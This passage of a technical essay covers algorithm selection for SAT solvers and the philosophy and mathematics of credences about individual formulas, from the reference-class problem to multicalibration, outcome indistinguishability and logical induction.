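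$$\frac{m_{\text{single}} - m_{\text{selector}}}{m_{\text{single}} - m_{\text{ideal}}} .$$

For example, if the single best solver averages 1,000 seconds, the ideal selector 200 and the actual selector 500, the actual selector closes 500/800 of the gap, or 62.5 percent. A negative share means that the selector does worse than always running the single best solver.

Lindauer and colleagues organised two competitions between selectors, covering SAT and other problems. The winner closed an average of 63 percent of the gap in 2015 and 62 percent in 2017, although the second contest had harder and more varied problems. The table gives the share of the gap closed on the SAT collections, rounded to the nearest percent. The last column shows the best entry's result for each collection, so no single selector did this well on all of them.

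| Formulas | Median entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 2011 | 92% | 96% |
| Handmade, 2011 | 66% | 70% |
| Industrial, 2011 | 0% | 13% |
| Random, 2012 | 0% | 23% |
| Handmade, 2012 | 68% | 75% |
| Industrial, 2012 | 10% | 41% |
| Industrial, 2003–2016 | 23% | 35% |

Selectors did worst on industrial formulas, although an ideal selector would be 13 to 22 times as fast on them as the single best solver. Computing some features of these formulas can take more than half the time limit. Dividing the time between several solvers doesn't help much either, because many of these formulas take a single solver most of the limit to solve.

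The low figures for random formulas from 2012 have a different cause. Most of the best solvers for them make random choices, and the data include only one run of each solver per formula. Suppose ten solvers all have exponentially distributed runtimes with a mean of 100 seconds. The fastest of ten recorded runs takes 10 seconds on average, so an ideal selector appears to be ten times as fast as any one solver. But a real selector cannot predict which solver will get a lucky seed, so it will average 100 seconds whichever solver it picks. Lindauer and colleagues advise against using this collection.

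Luck also affected the ranking of the selectors. The 2017 winner, ASAP.v2, closed about 98 percent of the gap on one collection. When the organisers reran it with 1,500 random seeds, fewer than one in 200 runs did as well. With its median result on that collection, it would have finished third overall.

### Recent selectors and the success of Kissat

Zhang and colleagues built GraSS, which uses a graph neural network to choose among seven solvers. They report shorter runtimes with GraSS than with any one of the seven or with earlier selectors, both on circuit-design formulas and on formulas from the 2022 SAT Competition's anniversary track. Stoll and colleagues point out that the circuit data are proprietary and that the competition test left out large formulas.

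Zhang and colleagues also took 30 competition formulas, shuffled the clauses of each 20 times and ran Kissat, a leading solver, on every version. For some formulas, the runtime varied greatly with clause order, possibly because the order affects how the solver lays out its data in memory. A network that ignores clause order, as NeuroSAT does, cannot predict these differences, so GraSS also receives each clause's position.

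All these selectors learn from other formulas, so they can fail on an unfamiliar one. *Cubing for Tuning* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2025) avoids this by taking its training examples from the formula itself. It splits the formula into many smaller problems by fixing some variables, tunes the solver's settings on a few of them, checks the new settings on others, and then solves the rest. On one formula about multiplier circuits, this took 139 seconds, compared with 242 for the same splitting without tuning and 5,279 for Kissat alone. Most of the improvement over Kissat therefore came from splitting the formula and solving the parts in parallel, which was already known to suit this problem.

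Single solvers remain very strong. Kissat won all the main tracks of the 2024 SAT Competition, according to *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025). Picat, a system for more general constraint problems, used Kissat as its only SAT solver in a 2025 contest (*Proceedings of the 2025 XCSP3 Competition*, 2025). *Combinatorial Geometry of Erdős–Szekeres Type Problems* (2026) attributes Kissat's speed to simplifying the formula during the search and adapting its search rules to the formula. A solver that adapts in this way already does part of what a selector does, without having to compute features first.

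Some solvers also learn while they run. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) cites kissat_mab_corephase, a Kissat variant from the 2025 competition. "MAB" stands for multi-armed bandit, a method that tries several options and gradually favours those that work best. Earlier variants with this label use it to choose between rules for picking the next variable.

Selection may still be useful despite Kissat's victories. A contest between individual solvers does not test a selector that could run Kissat on most formulas and another solver on the rest. How much such a selector would help depends on how often another solver is much faster than Kissat, and on whether quickly computed features can identify those cases.

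### When the probabilities themselves matter

SATzilla's medals are good evidence that its predictions contained information about individual formulas, since a selector without it could do no better than its best component solver. Winning is not evidence of calibration, though, because accurately estimating the probability that a choice is right does not improve a selector's results.

Even when a selector outputs probabilities, they may not be credences. GraSS gives each solver a probability, and training minimises the square of the expected time lost. Suppose that, among formulas the network cannot tell apart, solver A takes 10 seconds and B takes 100 on 70 percent of them, while A takes 910 and B takes 10 on the rest. If p is the probability given to A, the average loss is

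$$0.7\,[90(1-p)]^2 + 0.3\,[900p]^2 ,$$

which is smallest when p is about 0.02. The network therefore gives A a probability of 2 percent, although A is the faster solver 70 percent of the time. This leads to the right choice, since B averages 73 seconds and A 280. A selector that compared average log runtimes would choose A, so a good choice sometimes depends on the spread of the runtimes as well as their typical size.

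A *scheduler*, which divides the available time between solvers, needs probabilities that are accurate in themselves. Suppose we have an hour for a formula. Solver A has a 60 percent chance of finishing within 10 minutes and a 65 percent chance of finishing within the hour. Solver B has a 50 percent chance of finishing within 50 minutes and a 55 percent chance of finishing within the hour. A selector that picks one solver would run A and succeed 65 percent of the time. If the two solvers' failures are independent, running A for 10 minutes and then B for 50 succeeds 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent of the time.

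Now suppose the model wrongly puts A's chance of finishing within the hour at 95 percent and gets everything else right. The selector still picks A and loses nothing. But the scheduler now gives A the whole hour, because 95 percent is higher than 80, and the scheduler's real chance of success falls to 65 percent. Even correct probabilities for each solver may not be enough, because a formula that A fails to solve may also be unusually hard for B. The scheduler would then need B's chance of success given that A has failed.

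Xu and colleagues describe earlier work by Gagliolo and Schmidhuber in which several solvers run at once and each one's priority depends on its predicted runtime, given that it has not yet finished. The improved version of SATzilla instead chooses its presolvers and their time limits by trying 288 combinations on held-out formulas and keeping the one that works best. This doesn't require calibrated probability forecasts, but it produces one schedule for the whole collection, which may be a poor choice if the formulas change.

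## Does a frequency over many instances justify a credence about one?

An engineer has a random 3-SAT formula, F, with 500 variables and 2,130 clauses. She computes its slack variation and sign imbalance, and the two-feature tree puts it in the leaf where about 75 percent of formulas are unsatisfiable. The 75 percent describes a large group of formulas, of which F is only one. F itself either has a solution or doesn't, and nothing about it is random now that she has its clauses. So it isn't obvious why 75 percent should also be her credence, or degree of belief, that F is unsatisfiable.

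### One formula, several frequencies

Before computing anything, the engineer knows only that half the formulas from F's generator are unsatisfiable, so her credence that F is unsatisfiable is 0.5. The tree raises it to 0.75. Suppose she also runs a local-search program for two seconds, and it finds an assignment that satisfies all but one of F's clauses. The table gives invented but consistent counts for 1,000 formulas from the same generator.

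| What the formulas share with F | Formulas | Unsatisfiable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator and the size | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| The leaf of the tree | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| The near miss in local search | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Both the leaf and the near miss | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| Every clause | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0% or 100% |

Each number is calibrated over its own class, including the 0 or 1 that a solver returns when it finishes, so the engineer can't use calibration to decide which number to use for F. The logician John Venn described this *reference-class problem* in the nineteenth century, when the usual examples were about how long a particular person would live.

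The engineer can't combine the 75 and the 30 percent by arithmetic, either. Given the totals in the table, anywhere from none to all of the 40 formulas in both groups could be unsatisfiable, so she has to count the ones that are.

A common answer, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Narrower classes do improve the Brier score, where lower is better. If a forecaster gives each formula the share for its group, the score is 0.250 with no features, 0.240 with the near miss, 0.223 with the leaf and 0.216 with both. But narrow classes have few members. The 55 percent comes from 40 formulas, so sampling error could easily move it by eight points, and a class of three formulas would be almost useless.

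The rule has a further difficulty when applied to a logical fact. A doctor looking for the narrowest class of similar patients runs out of measurements, but the engineer already has all of F, and the features she could compute from it include whether it is satisfiable. If she followed the rule literally, she would have to solve F, which takes about 20 minutes at this size. The rule helps her only if it is restricted to features she has already computed.

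*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argues that the reference-class problem, often raised against defining probability as frequency, also affects versions of the other main accounts, including subjective ones. Hájek's partial remedy is to treat all probability as conditional. F then has one probability of being unsatisfiable given the leaf, another given the near miss, and so on, but no unconditional one. This removes the apparent conflict between 75 and 30 percent. But Hájek concedes that someone who has to act still needs to know which condition to use.

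### Probability as a property of the procedure

A strict frequentist denies that a single formula such as F has a probability of being unsatisfiable. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that the probability of dying within a year belongs to a class of people and means nothing for one person. On this view, 75 percent is how often a procedure gives the right answer. The procedure is to draw a formula from the generator, check that it reaches the leaf, and answer "unsatisfiable".

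This is often all that anyone needs. Suppose the engineer has to classify the 300 formulas in the leaf, and earns a dollar for each right answer and loses two for each wrong one. If she answers "unsatisfiable" every time, she earns $225 and loses $150, and she can know in advance that she will profit without believing anything about any particular formula. The frequentist can also choose between procedures by their average scores, as researchers do when they compare satisfiability classifiers.

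She may have only F and never see another formula. The usual reply is that she makes many one-off decisions in her life and will do well over all of them if she follows frequencies. But those decisions form another reference class, and she still has to choose a frequency for the decision about F. If she chooses the procedure with the best average score, she will use 55 percent and bet on F exactly as someone with a credence of 0.55 would, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call that number a credence.

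Calling it a credence doesn't solve the problem either. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors should interpret probabilities as credences about individual patients. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the real problem is deciding which objective considerations should determine the judgement. The engineer faces this problem when choosing between the leaf and the near miss.

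A large number of predictions makes the choice easier. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish the problem of finding one individual's probability from the problem of making many such predictions at once. They argue that statistical methods can greatly reduce the second problem but cannot solve the first. The table shows why scale helps. The tree and the local search give very different forecasts for the 40 formulas in both groups, so at least one of them must be badly wrong there on average. The labels show that both are. Changing the tree's forecast for these formulas from 75 to 55 percent lowers its Brier score over all 1,000 by 0.04 × 0.2², or 0.0016. Every correction of this sort lowers the score, which can't go below zero, so two forecasters can't have large disagreements over large groups for long if they keep checking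 the labels. (*Multicalibration*, a stricter form of calibration, applies the same idea to many groups.)

None of this gives F an individual probability. One can at least imagine that each patient has a true risk of, say, 62 percent that no amount of data would reveal. But the only candidates for F's true probability are 0 and 1, and the engineer can find out which it is by running the solver. She therefore wants the most useful number she can get without running the solver to the end, rather than an estimate of a hidden probability between 0 and 1.

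### De Finetti and exchangeable formulas

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician and one of the founders of subjective probability, took credences as basic and asked when a person with coherent credences has to follow a frequency. His answer uses *exchangeability*. A set of formulas is exchangeable for someone if their credence in any particular pattern of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas depends only on how many are unsatisfiable, not on which ones.

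Suppose the engineer considers 100 formulas exchangeable and learns that exactly 75 are unsatisfiable, but not which ones. She sees no relevant difference between the formulas, so she must give each the same credence of being unsatisfiable. These credences add up to the number she expects to be unsatisfiable, which is 75. Each credence is therefore 75/100, whether or not the formulas are random.

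Usually she knows only about past formulas. If she considers F exchangeable with the 300 in the leaf, and at first thought every possible long-run share of unsatisfiable formulas equally likely, then after seeing 225 unsatisfiable ones her credence that F is unsatisfiable is (225 + 1)/(300 + 2), or 74.8 percent. Different initial expectations would give a slightly different number, but with enough examples almost any would give a credence close to the observed frequency.

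The mathematician and philosopher Gottlob Frege, in a passage that MacFie quotes, doubted that this kind of reasoning suits mathematics, because mathematics lacks the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere. Any two numbers, or any two formulas, have different properties that determine the answer, whereas two drops of rain may be alike in every way that matters. A defender of exchangeability can reply that it describes the engineer's knowledge rather than the formulas. She can see that F's clauses differ from those of the other 300, but she can't tell which answer the differences make more likely.

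This reply works only for someone with limited reasoning ability. A logically omniscient engineer would know which formulas were unsatisfiable and would never consider a mixed group exchangeable. De Finetti's standard of coherence, applied to mathematical statements, requires this omniscience. The subjective account therefore needs a weaker standard of coherence before it can apply to F.

It also depends heavily on the judgement of similarity. The engineer could consider F exchangeable with the formulas in the leaf or with the near misses, but not with both once she has seen that their frequencies differ. De Finetti thought that this judgement was hers to make. Hájek objects that accounts which constrain credences so little escape the reference-class problem only by failing to explain why credences should guide decisions. Past formulas do provide some check on the judgement. Here, frequencies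 within the leaf differ sharply between near misses and the rest, so anyone who knows the result of the local search would be mistaken to treat the whole leaf as exchangeable.

### What the engineer has worked out so far

The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms are a standard foundation for subjective probability, but he saw that they were unreasonable for mathematical questions. A person who has to bet on a distant digit of π must compute it to comply with the theory, which Savage noted would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the bet could win.

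Suppose the engineer wins a dollar if she correctly guesses whether F is satisfiable, and her credence that it isn't is 0.75. Guessing now is worth 75 cents on average. Solving F first would guarantee her the dollar, so the answer is worth 25 cents to her. If 20 minutes of computer time costs more than that, she should guess.

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012; first published in 1967), Hacking responds to Savage by weakening the axioms. In Hacking's version, a person has to give a statement probability 0 only if they know it is false, and they don't automatically know everything that follows from what they know. Even if "F is satisfiable" is logically impossible, it remains possible for the engineer until she has worked out otherwise, so she can give it a credence of 0.25 without being irrational. If she knows that one statement implies another, her credences still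 have to respect that.

Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing, had similar ideas and called a probability that changes through thought alone a *dynamic probability*. One of his examples was chess. Every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, and a player can see the whole board, but the player's estimate of the chance of winning changes with further analysis. For F, the engineer's dynamic probability of unsatisfiability starts at 0.5, rises to 0.75 after the tree, falls to 0.55 after the local search and ends at 0 or 1. These values are consistent because each is based on a different amount of computation.

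This also gives the best answer to the reference-class problem for computational facts. The engineer should use all the relevant results she has already computed, if she has the statistics to interpret them. Once she has run the local search, she can't go back to 0.75 just because it is closer to what she hoped. She doesn't have to account for features she hasn't computed, but she should compute them if the improvement is worth the computing time.

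One objection is that this makes it too easy to be rational. Someone who computes nothing and says 0.5 is as coherent, in Hacking's sense, as someone who has spent an hour on F. Calling both coherent seems right, as long as coherence isn't the only standard. The second person will have a better average score, and the first may have been careless not to look further if the stakes were high. A more serious objection is that Hacking's axioms permit almost any number. Before solving F, the engineer could give it a credence of 0.02 without breaking them. To arrive at 0.55, she needs the frequencies and a judgement that F is like the formulas they come from. We therefore need de Finetti's account to explain where such a number comes from, since Hacking's explains only why it isn't incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the philosopher Ellery Eells later found flaws in Hacking's solution,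 though Eells shared the aim of weakening the requirement that no bookmaker could ever exploit the reasoner.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, take a different approach to what they call Savage's challenge, which is to represent uncertainty so that people can learn from mere thinking or computing. One existing strategy is to relax the rule that the statements with probabilities must include all their logical combinations. Another is Good's "statistician's stooge", an assistant who sees all the evidence but passes on only part of it. The two-feature tree works much like such an assistant. If the engineer saw only its report, F could be any of a huge number of formulas for all she knew, and a credence of 0.75 would satisfy even the standard axioms. But she also has the clauses, so she would be ignoring evidence, and Seidenfeld and colleagues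 describe this strategy as violating the principle that one should use all of one's evidence. Good himself proved that evidence never makes decisions worse on average if using it takes no effort, but that condition doesn't hold here, because working out what the clauses imply takes effort even though reading them takes almost none.

Their own proposal is to accept that such credences are incoherent and measure by how much. Suppose F is in fact unsatisfiable. A ticket that pays a dollar if F is satisfiable is worth nothing in any possible circumstances, so someone who pays 25 cents for it is certain to lose 25 cents. The *rate of incoherence* is the guaranteed loss in proportion to the size of the bets. On the simplest scale, a price of 25 cents has a rate of 0.25 and a price of 50 cents has a rate of 0.5. By this measure, the engineer makes partial progress when she consults the tree, because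 her credence becomes less incoherent. The all-or-nothing standard doesn't recognize that progress.

However, she can't calculate this rate for F without knowing whether F is satisfiable. If it is, the tree has raised her rate from 0.5 to 0.75. She could average the rate over the formulas in the leaf, where a credence of 0.75 has a mean rate of 0.375. A credence of 1 has a lower mean rate, 0.25, even though it is wrong for a quarter of them. The rate measures how far a set of prices is from coherence, but the Brier score is a better guide to which price to choose.

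### Formulas drawn at random and formulas chosen to mislead

The three accounts agree in practice when the generator draws F at random and the engineer knows only which leaf it reached. The frequentist recommends a procedure that is right 75 percent of the time, the subjectivist has good reason to consider F exchangeable with earlier formulas in the leaf, and 0.75 reflects everything the engineer has worked out. Similarly, most people would say that a coin that has landed under someone's hand has a 50 percent chance of being heads, even though the result is already fixed.

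The agreement holds only if the way F reached her does not depend on F's answer. This condition can fail even when no one means to mislead her, for instance if she uses the tree only after a solver has run out of time.

A rival who knows how the tree works can do far more damage by deliberately looking for satisfiable formulas that it classifies as unsatisfiable. About 30 percent of random formulas reach the leaf and a quarter of those are satisfiable, so about one draw in 13 is suitable. With 100 variables, a solver settles each draw almost instantly. With 500, the rival can avoid the solver by first choosing a hidden assignment, then writing clauses in which that assignment makes either one or two of the three literals true, with equal probability. Every such formula is satisfiable. Each literal is as likely to be false as true under the hidden assignment, so the average sign imbalance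 is the same as in ordinary random formulas. The rival then computes the two features and keeps the formulas that reach the leaf.

On these formulas, a credence of 0.75 in "unsatisfiable" has a Brier score of 0.75², or 0.56, which is more than twice the 0.25 that a constant credence of 0.5 would score. If the engineer switches to 0.25, a rival who finds out can send unsatisfiable formulas instead. Only a credence of 0.5 limits her loss to 0.25 whatever the rival does. This is why MacFie rejects worst-case performance as a standard for predictors.

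The frequentist correctly points out that the old frequency describes a source that F didn't come from, but has no replacement to offer. The subjective account is more helpful. The engineer should no longer consider F exchangeable with the training formulas, because how it was chosen is a relevant difference. If she thinks a third of the formulas she receives in this leaf come from a rival who always sends satisfiable ones, her credence that F is unsatisfiable should be 0.75 × 2/3, or 0.5. If she thinks half do, it should be 0.375. The account can't help if she doesn't suspect a rival, since the tree will still be as accurate as before on random formulas.

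For a bounded reasoner, the rival's behaviour is also evidence. Someone who offers a large bet on F may have solved it or written it around a solution, so the engineer can get information about the answer from the offer that would otherwise require computation.

For some problems, she can defeat the rival by randomizing the question. With the lists of rearrangements of five objects that He and colleagues studied, anyone can convert a given list into a completely random one and recover the original answer afterwards. A frequency over random lists then applies to whichever list the rival chose. Nobody knows how to do this for 3-SAT.

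### Famous open questions

Mathematicians also have credences about questions such as whether P differs from NP, which no generator produced. One could count how often famous conjectures turned out to be true, how often most experts were right about one, or how often a problem that had been open for 50 years was resolved as expected. These classes would probably give different frequencies. They are also small, and the conjectures in them became famous for reasons that may be related to whether they are true.

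Some famous questions cover a class of cases that can be tested. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Every map people tried before the theorem was proved in 1976 could be coloured this way. MacFie mentions a result that makes such trials more informative than they seem. If any counterexample exists, the chance that a random map is also a counterexample approaches 100 percent as the maps get larger. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.5 in the theorem and tests a random map so large that it would fail 99 percent of the time if the theorem were false. If the map can be coloured, their credence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 99 percent. But nobody can know how large the map must be, because that depends on the unknown counterexample.

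The logician Kurt Gödel gave another example, the claim that for every n above 1, at least one digit of π between the n-th and the n²-th is not zero. He thought the claim's probability approaches 1 as one checks it for larger n. The philosopher George Boolos wondered whether it makes sense to ask at which n the probability passes 0.999.

If the digits of π behave like independent random digits, the chance that all the digits strictly between the n-th and the n²-th are zero is 10^−(n² − n − 1). For n = 3 this is one in 100,000, and larger n add almost nothing to the total. Checking n = 2, which involves only the third digit, therefore leaves a chance of about one in 100,000 that the claim has an exception. Checking every n up to 10 leaves a chance of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Hardly anyone should be that confident in the claim, because nobody has proved that the digits behave this way. Most of the uncertainty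 is about this broader assumption, which has no obvious reference class of its own.

The accounts differ most here. A strict frequentist assigns no probability to whether P differs from NP, which is consistent but gives little help to a mathematician deciding what to work on. De Finetti's account lets the mathematician state betting odds, but little constrains them, and the bet may never be settled. MacFie avoids unsettled bets by considering only problems that an algorithm can decide. Hacking's weaker axioms require only that the odds respect the implications the mathematician has found.

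A single statement can't separate good methods from lucky ones, so MacFie suggests analysing the method behind the credence. This makes sense because people tend to apply the same rules of thumb to many problems. If a mathematician recorded credences for several hundred lesser conjectures, we could score the ones that other people later settled. A good record would be some reason to take their credence about P versus NP seriously, provided one considers that problem similar enough to those conjectures.

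## Consistency and other standards beyond average calibration

A predictor can have a good average record and still give two forecasts that contradict each other, or be badly wrong about a kind of formula that a simple test would pick out. Several stricter standards address such errors. One requires forecasts to respect the logical links between claims. The others measure how well forecasts hold up against tests, rival algorithms or bettors with limited computing power.

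### A formula and its branches

Take a formula F and one of its variables, x. Setting x to true gives a smaller formula F₁, and setting it to false gives another, F₀. These are the two branches that a solver would explore. F is satisfiable exactly when at least one branch is, so a predictor's probabilities should obey

$$\max\{P(F_1), P(F_0)\} \;\le\; P(F) \;\le\; P(F_1) + P(F_0).$$

If the branches get probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, for example, F should get between 0.55 and 0.85. The exact value depends on how likely it is that both branches are satisfiable. If the branches were independent, it would be 0.685.

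Suppose a predictor instead gives F a probability of 0.40 and F₁ a probability of 0.55, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices. Each ticket pays a dollar if its formula is satisfiable. The bettor buys a ticket on F for 40 cents and sells one on F₁ for 55 cents, which leaves 15 cents before any payout.

| Which formulas are satisfiable | Bettor receives on F | Bettor pays on F₁ | Bettor's profit |
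|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0.15 |
| F but not F₁ | $1 | $0 | $1.15 |
| Both | $1 | $1 | $0.15 |

The predictor loses at least 15 cents in every case. To make a sure profit from the price of F alone, the bettor would have to know whether F is satisfiable. Here the bettor only needs to know that any solution to a branch is also a solution to F, so the predictor could have avoided the loss with almost no computation. Replacing both forecasts with 0.475 would lower their total squared error by at least 0.011 in all three cases, without any new information about F.

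Calibration doesn't prevent such contradictions. Suppose a predictor gives 0.5 to every formula from a balanced source, but judges branches better and gives some of them 0.8. Both sets of forecasts can be calibrated, yet they contradict each other whenever a branch gets 0.8. The forecast for the formula should have used the information in its branches.

It would be too much to require consistency at every depth. Anyone can check whether a complete assignment satisfies the formula, and a predictor that was right about all complete assignments and obeyed the bounds at every level above them would have to give F a probability of 0 or 1. Still, the violations can be very small. If F is unsatisfiable and has a price of 0.40, its branches might get 0.20 each, their branches 0.10, and so on. If refuting F by plain branching takes a million dead ends, the average violation needs to be only about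 0.40 divided by a million, and a bettor would have to buy tickets on all million dead ends to collect the 40 cents.

Some learned predictors satisfy simpler kinds of consistency by design. For example, renaming the variables or reordering the clauses cannot change NeuroSAT's output. Nothing similar enforces the branch bounds. F₁ is equivalent to F with an extra clause containing only x, so the lower bound is a case of the rule that adding a clause should never raise the probability. When Cameron and colleagues removed clauses, their network's predictions generally followed this rule. But setting a variable in a 3-SAT formula also shortens clauses. At the phase transition, it removes about six clauses and shortens about six others to two literals, and a network trained only on three-literal clauses may misjudge the resulting formula.

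A researcher could test the bounds by running the network on F, F₁ and F₀. The test requires no labels, so it could include formulas too hard for any solver.

Language models have no built-in guarantee of giving the same answer when the wording changes. Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by more than 20 points on rewritten programs, so it predicted different outputs for equivalent programs at least a fifth of the time. They did not measure whether its probabilities also changed.

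### Calibration within every recognisable group

Average calibration can also hide errors within groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from lending. If few people in a community repay their loans, a bank could assign everyone there the community's average chance of repayment. The forecasts would be calibrated but would harm the members who were likely to repay.

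Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' remedy, *multicalibration*, starts with a list of groups, which may overlap. Within each group, the fraction of claims with forecast v that are true must be within α of v. The list can't include every possible group, because the satisfiable formulas are a group and the predictor would have to give all of them a probability near 1. They therefore include only groups that a test of limited size can recognise, such as a small decision tree.

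Their learning algorithm repeatedly searches for a group and a forecast value where the forecast differs from the observed frequency by more than α, then shifts those forecasts towards that frequency. The table shows a simple version applied to the engineer's 1,000 invented formulas, with α = 0.1. The groups are the formulas in the tree's leaf, the near misses in local search, and the whole collection.

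| Formulas corrected | Number | Share satisfiable | New forecast | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, at the start | 1,000 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| In the leaf, forecast 0.50 | 300 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.231 |
| Near misses, forecast 0.50 | 160 | 76% | 0.76 | 0.220 |
| Near misses, forecast 0.25 | 40 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.219 |

The algorithm then stops. The largest remaining error is for the 540 formulas whose prediction is still 0.50, of which 56 percent are satisfiable. The last correction resolves the reference-class problem for the 40 formulas in both groups by counting them separately.

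Each correction lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited, and so is the size of the final predictor. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that if circuits of size s can recognise the groups, and every group contains at least a share γ of all instances, then a predictor circuit of size proportional to s/(α⁴γ) is enough. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, s/(α⁴γ) is 1.6 million times s, though few real problems are likely to need so many corrections. Their simplest bound on the number of labelled examples is far larger. It is proportional to the logarithm of the number of groups times 1/(α⁶γ⁶), which is 64 trillion for the same values, but they go on to improve it.

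Finding a group to correct can also take a lot of computation. Checking each group in turn takes time proportional to the number of groups, which is enormous when they are defined by small decision trees. A learning algorithm can speed up the search if it can find a group whose membership is even slightly correlated with the remaining errors. This task is called weak agnostic learning ("agnostic" because it doesn't assume that any rule predicts the answers well), and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is about as hard.

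*Omnipredictors* (2021) shows that multicalibration is a form of *boosting*, which builds a strong predictor from many weak rules. It also shows that the resulting predictor can compete with the best predictor in a class that may be much more powerful than the weak rules. The corrections can also start from an existing predictor, such as a trained network, without increasing its squared error.

Ordinary training has a similar effect because it also lowers a strictly proper score through many small adjustments. If a network can represent a correction for some group, further training will tend to make that correction. But the network cannot correct its predictions for groups it cannot recognise. For example, a standard graph network cannot distinguish the satisfiable ring of six literals from the unsatisfiable pair of rings, although a short program that counts rings can.

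### Telling real answers from simulated ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, start from the idea that a forecast of 0.7 should be as good as a description of a weighted coin. Take a formula F with forecast p(F). A test A receives F together with either its true answer o or a simulated answer õ, which is "satisfiable" with probability p(F), and the test outputs 0 or 1. The predictor p is *outcome indistinguishable* for a class of tests if, for every test in the class,

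$$\big|\Pr[A(F, o; p) = 1] - \Pr[A(F, \tilde{o}; p) = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where the probabilities are over formulas drawn from the source and any random choices. The definition allows the true answers to be completely determined in advance, so it applies to satisfiability without change. On formulas built from a hard-core predicate, a constant forecast of 0.5 passes every fast test.

The requirement is stricter for ordinary formulas. A test could run MiniSat for five seconds and output 1 whenever the solver's result contradicts the answer it received. True answers never contradict the solver, so to pass the test, simulated answers may contradict it with probability at most ε. The predictor must therefore be about as capable as the tests it is meant to pass, in the sense that it must put almost all its probability on the right answer for nearly all the formulas that MiniSat can solve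 in five seconds.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels, depending on what a test can learn about the predictor:

- It receives only formulas and answers.
- It also receives the forecast for each formula.
- It can obtain the predictor's forecasts for other formulas of its choice.
- It can read the predictor's code.

The first level is equivalent to requiring the average forecast in each group to be right. The second is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, a stronger condition. At both levels, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² is enough for tests of size s. At the third level, if each test can obtain q forecasts, the predictor that Dwork and colleagues construct has size s·q^{O(1/ε²)}. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is 100 times a constant. They also show that, under plausible complexity assumptions, predictors for the top two levels cannot always have a size polynomial in the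 size of the tests and 1/ε.

A test at the third level could also obtain forecasts for a formula's branches. It could then collect every formula F whose branch F₁ gets a forecast at least 0.1 higher than F does. In that group, F is satisfiable at least as often as F₁, so the forecasts for F are too low on average, the forecasts for F₁ are too high, or both. Therefore, if inconsistency between formulas and their branches is widespread, a simple test can always find a group in which the forecasts are miscalibrated.

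### Forecasts that no fast algorithm can improve

Kosoy's optimal polynomial-time estimators have to compete with every fast algorithm instead of a chosen list of tests. Let D^k be the distribution of instances at size k, and let y(x) be 1 if the answer for x is yes and 0 if it is no. A fast algorithm P is optimal if, for every fast algorithm Q, there is a negligible function ε such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\big[(P(x)-y(x))^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\big[(Q(x)-y(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k).$$

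In average-case complexity, a problem can be called easy if a fast algorithm is right on all but a negligible share of instances, or equivalently, if a fast estimator has negligible squared error. Kosoy keeps the distributions and the time limit but calls an estimator optimal if it reaches the lowest error that fast algorithms can, however large. Every problem that is easy on average therefore has an optimal estimator. If one-way functions exist, some problems that are not easy also have one, including the prediction of hard-core predicates.

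Suppose a fast algorithm S, with outputs between −1 and 1, could partly predict the errors of P, so that the average of (y − P)S is some c > 0. Adding cS to the forecasts would change the mean squared error by −2c² + c²E[S²], a reduction of at least c². If P is optimal, c² must be negligible. Now let S output 1 for members of some group and 0 otherwise. Then P must be right on average within that group. So, up to some technical conditions, an optimal estimator is close to multicalibrated for every group that a fast algorithm can recognise, provided the group isn't too rare and the instances are large.

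Under a slightly stronger definition, optimal estimators also add like probabilities. Kosoy proves that if two properties exclude each other, the sum of their optimal estimators is optimal for "one or the other". By similar reasoning, P(F) − P(F₁) should be an optimal estimate of the chance that F is satisfiable but F₁ is not. If this difference were often well below zero, raising it to zero would noticeably reduce the squared error, so the estimate would not be optimal. Contradictions such as 0.40 for F and 0.55 for its branch F₁ must therefore become rare or small as formulas grow, as long as both forecasts can use the whole formula.

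We can't always find an optimal estimator. Kosoy proves that one exists for every problem, in a somewhat weaker sense, if the algorithm receives a short string of *advice* for each input size. But this is almost trivial, because the advice can specify the best program of that size, and computing the advice may take extremely long or be impossible. Without advice, Kosoy's general construction needs a fast way to generate instances with their answers. Nobody knows how to do this for random 3-SAT at the transition, because writing clauses around a hidden solution changes the distribution, and solving ordinary random formulas takes too long.

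Training a network serves a similar goal, but it covers only the corrections that the network's design can represent and its training can find. The networks of Cameron and colleagues were more accurate than a decision forest on the same formulas, which suggests that the forest was missing information a fast algorithm could use. The networks may also be missing some, and experiments at fixed sizes can't rule out a better predictor, although they can reveal one.

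### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

The last three standards all need a distribution of instances. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces it with a market that runs forever. Every day, a reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for each statement in a formal language, such as "this program prints 7". A separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders are fast algorithms that place orders based on past and current prices.

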